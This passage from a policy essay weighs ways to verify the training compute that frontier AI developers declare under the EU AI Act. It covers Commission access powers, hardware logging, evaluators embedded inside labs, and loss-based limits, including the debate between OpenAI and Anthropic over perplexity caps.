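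To go further, an official would need access to the developer's systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the answers to its requests are insufficient, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

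Under that regulation, the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for access up to the level that the provider gives its own employees. The list doesn't mention training logs, but it is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that they are included. A provider could reply that the regulation applies to access to a model, not to records of a finished run. Asking for the logs under Article 91 would avoid this dispute, and experts with employee-level access could then check them against the company's systems.

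The most thorough solution that Erben and colleagues discuss is to build the check into the hardware. Chips would log their own activity, inspectors would read the logs regularly, and governments would track chips from the factory. The check would work the same way on rented and owned machines. The technology isn't available yet, and the scheme would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

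### Assessors inside the laboratories

Erben and colleagues note that direct verification requires the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. Some developers have begun to admit outsiders for other purposes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how the company allocates its compute and describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor such measurements. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams.

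An embedded assessor could read the scheduler's records, see what each job was for and compare the total with the declared figure, which no outside method can do. The assessor could also check items that don't appear on invoices, such as how much synthetic text the developer generated and threw away.

Publishing the result may be harder. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how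 much they are taking on trust.

A compute check would suit this arrangement better than a risk judgement does. The assessor could state that a declared figure is accurate to within 30% and list the kinds of record it examined, without revealing the model's size or its training data. METR assessed the pace of research, and as of early December 2026 no embedded assessor appears to have published such a statement about a model's training compute.

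It's less clear whether the Commission could use the same assessors. When it appoints an expert to evaluate a model, the implementing regulation requires it to consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation with a standing agreement to work inside a laboratory would have to explain that agreement, but wouldn't be automatically disqualified. It would be a pity if it were, because these assessors will know the companies' records best.

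### Limits based on predicting text

Erben and colleagues suggest one more check, which starts from the finished model. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens in the test. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

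Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, so an official could in principle test a model and infer how much compute its first training stage took. The experts suggest this for spot checks of models declared well below the threshold. The estimate is imprecise because the curve is flat. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, doubling the compute cuts it by only 3.4%. A developer that cut the loss by 3.4% with better data would seem to have used twice the compute it did.

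In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared limits on the loss itself, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Laboratories would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

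To check a declared figure, an assessor with access to the model and a private set of texts could repeat this measurement quickly, whereas nobody can repeat a training run of several million chip-hours. The assessor would not have to account for idle machines, shared GPUs or merged weights. However, the assessor would need the model as it was before later training, which companies seldom release, and would have to test every laboratory's models on the same text for the figures to be comparable.

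Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He says it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

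The objection about reinforcement learning seems the most serious, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. A laboratory could stop pretraining at an agreed loss and then use as much compute as it liked on later training without changing the measured loss. The EU's cumulative compute total would rise with every such run, because it includes the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore still need a compute figure beside it, and someone with access to the job records would have to check that figure.
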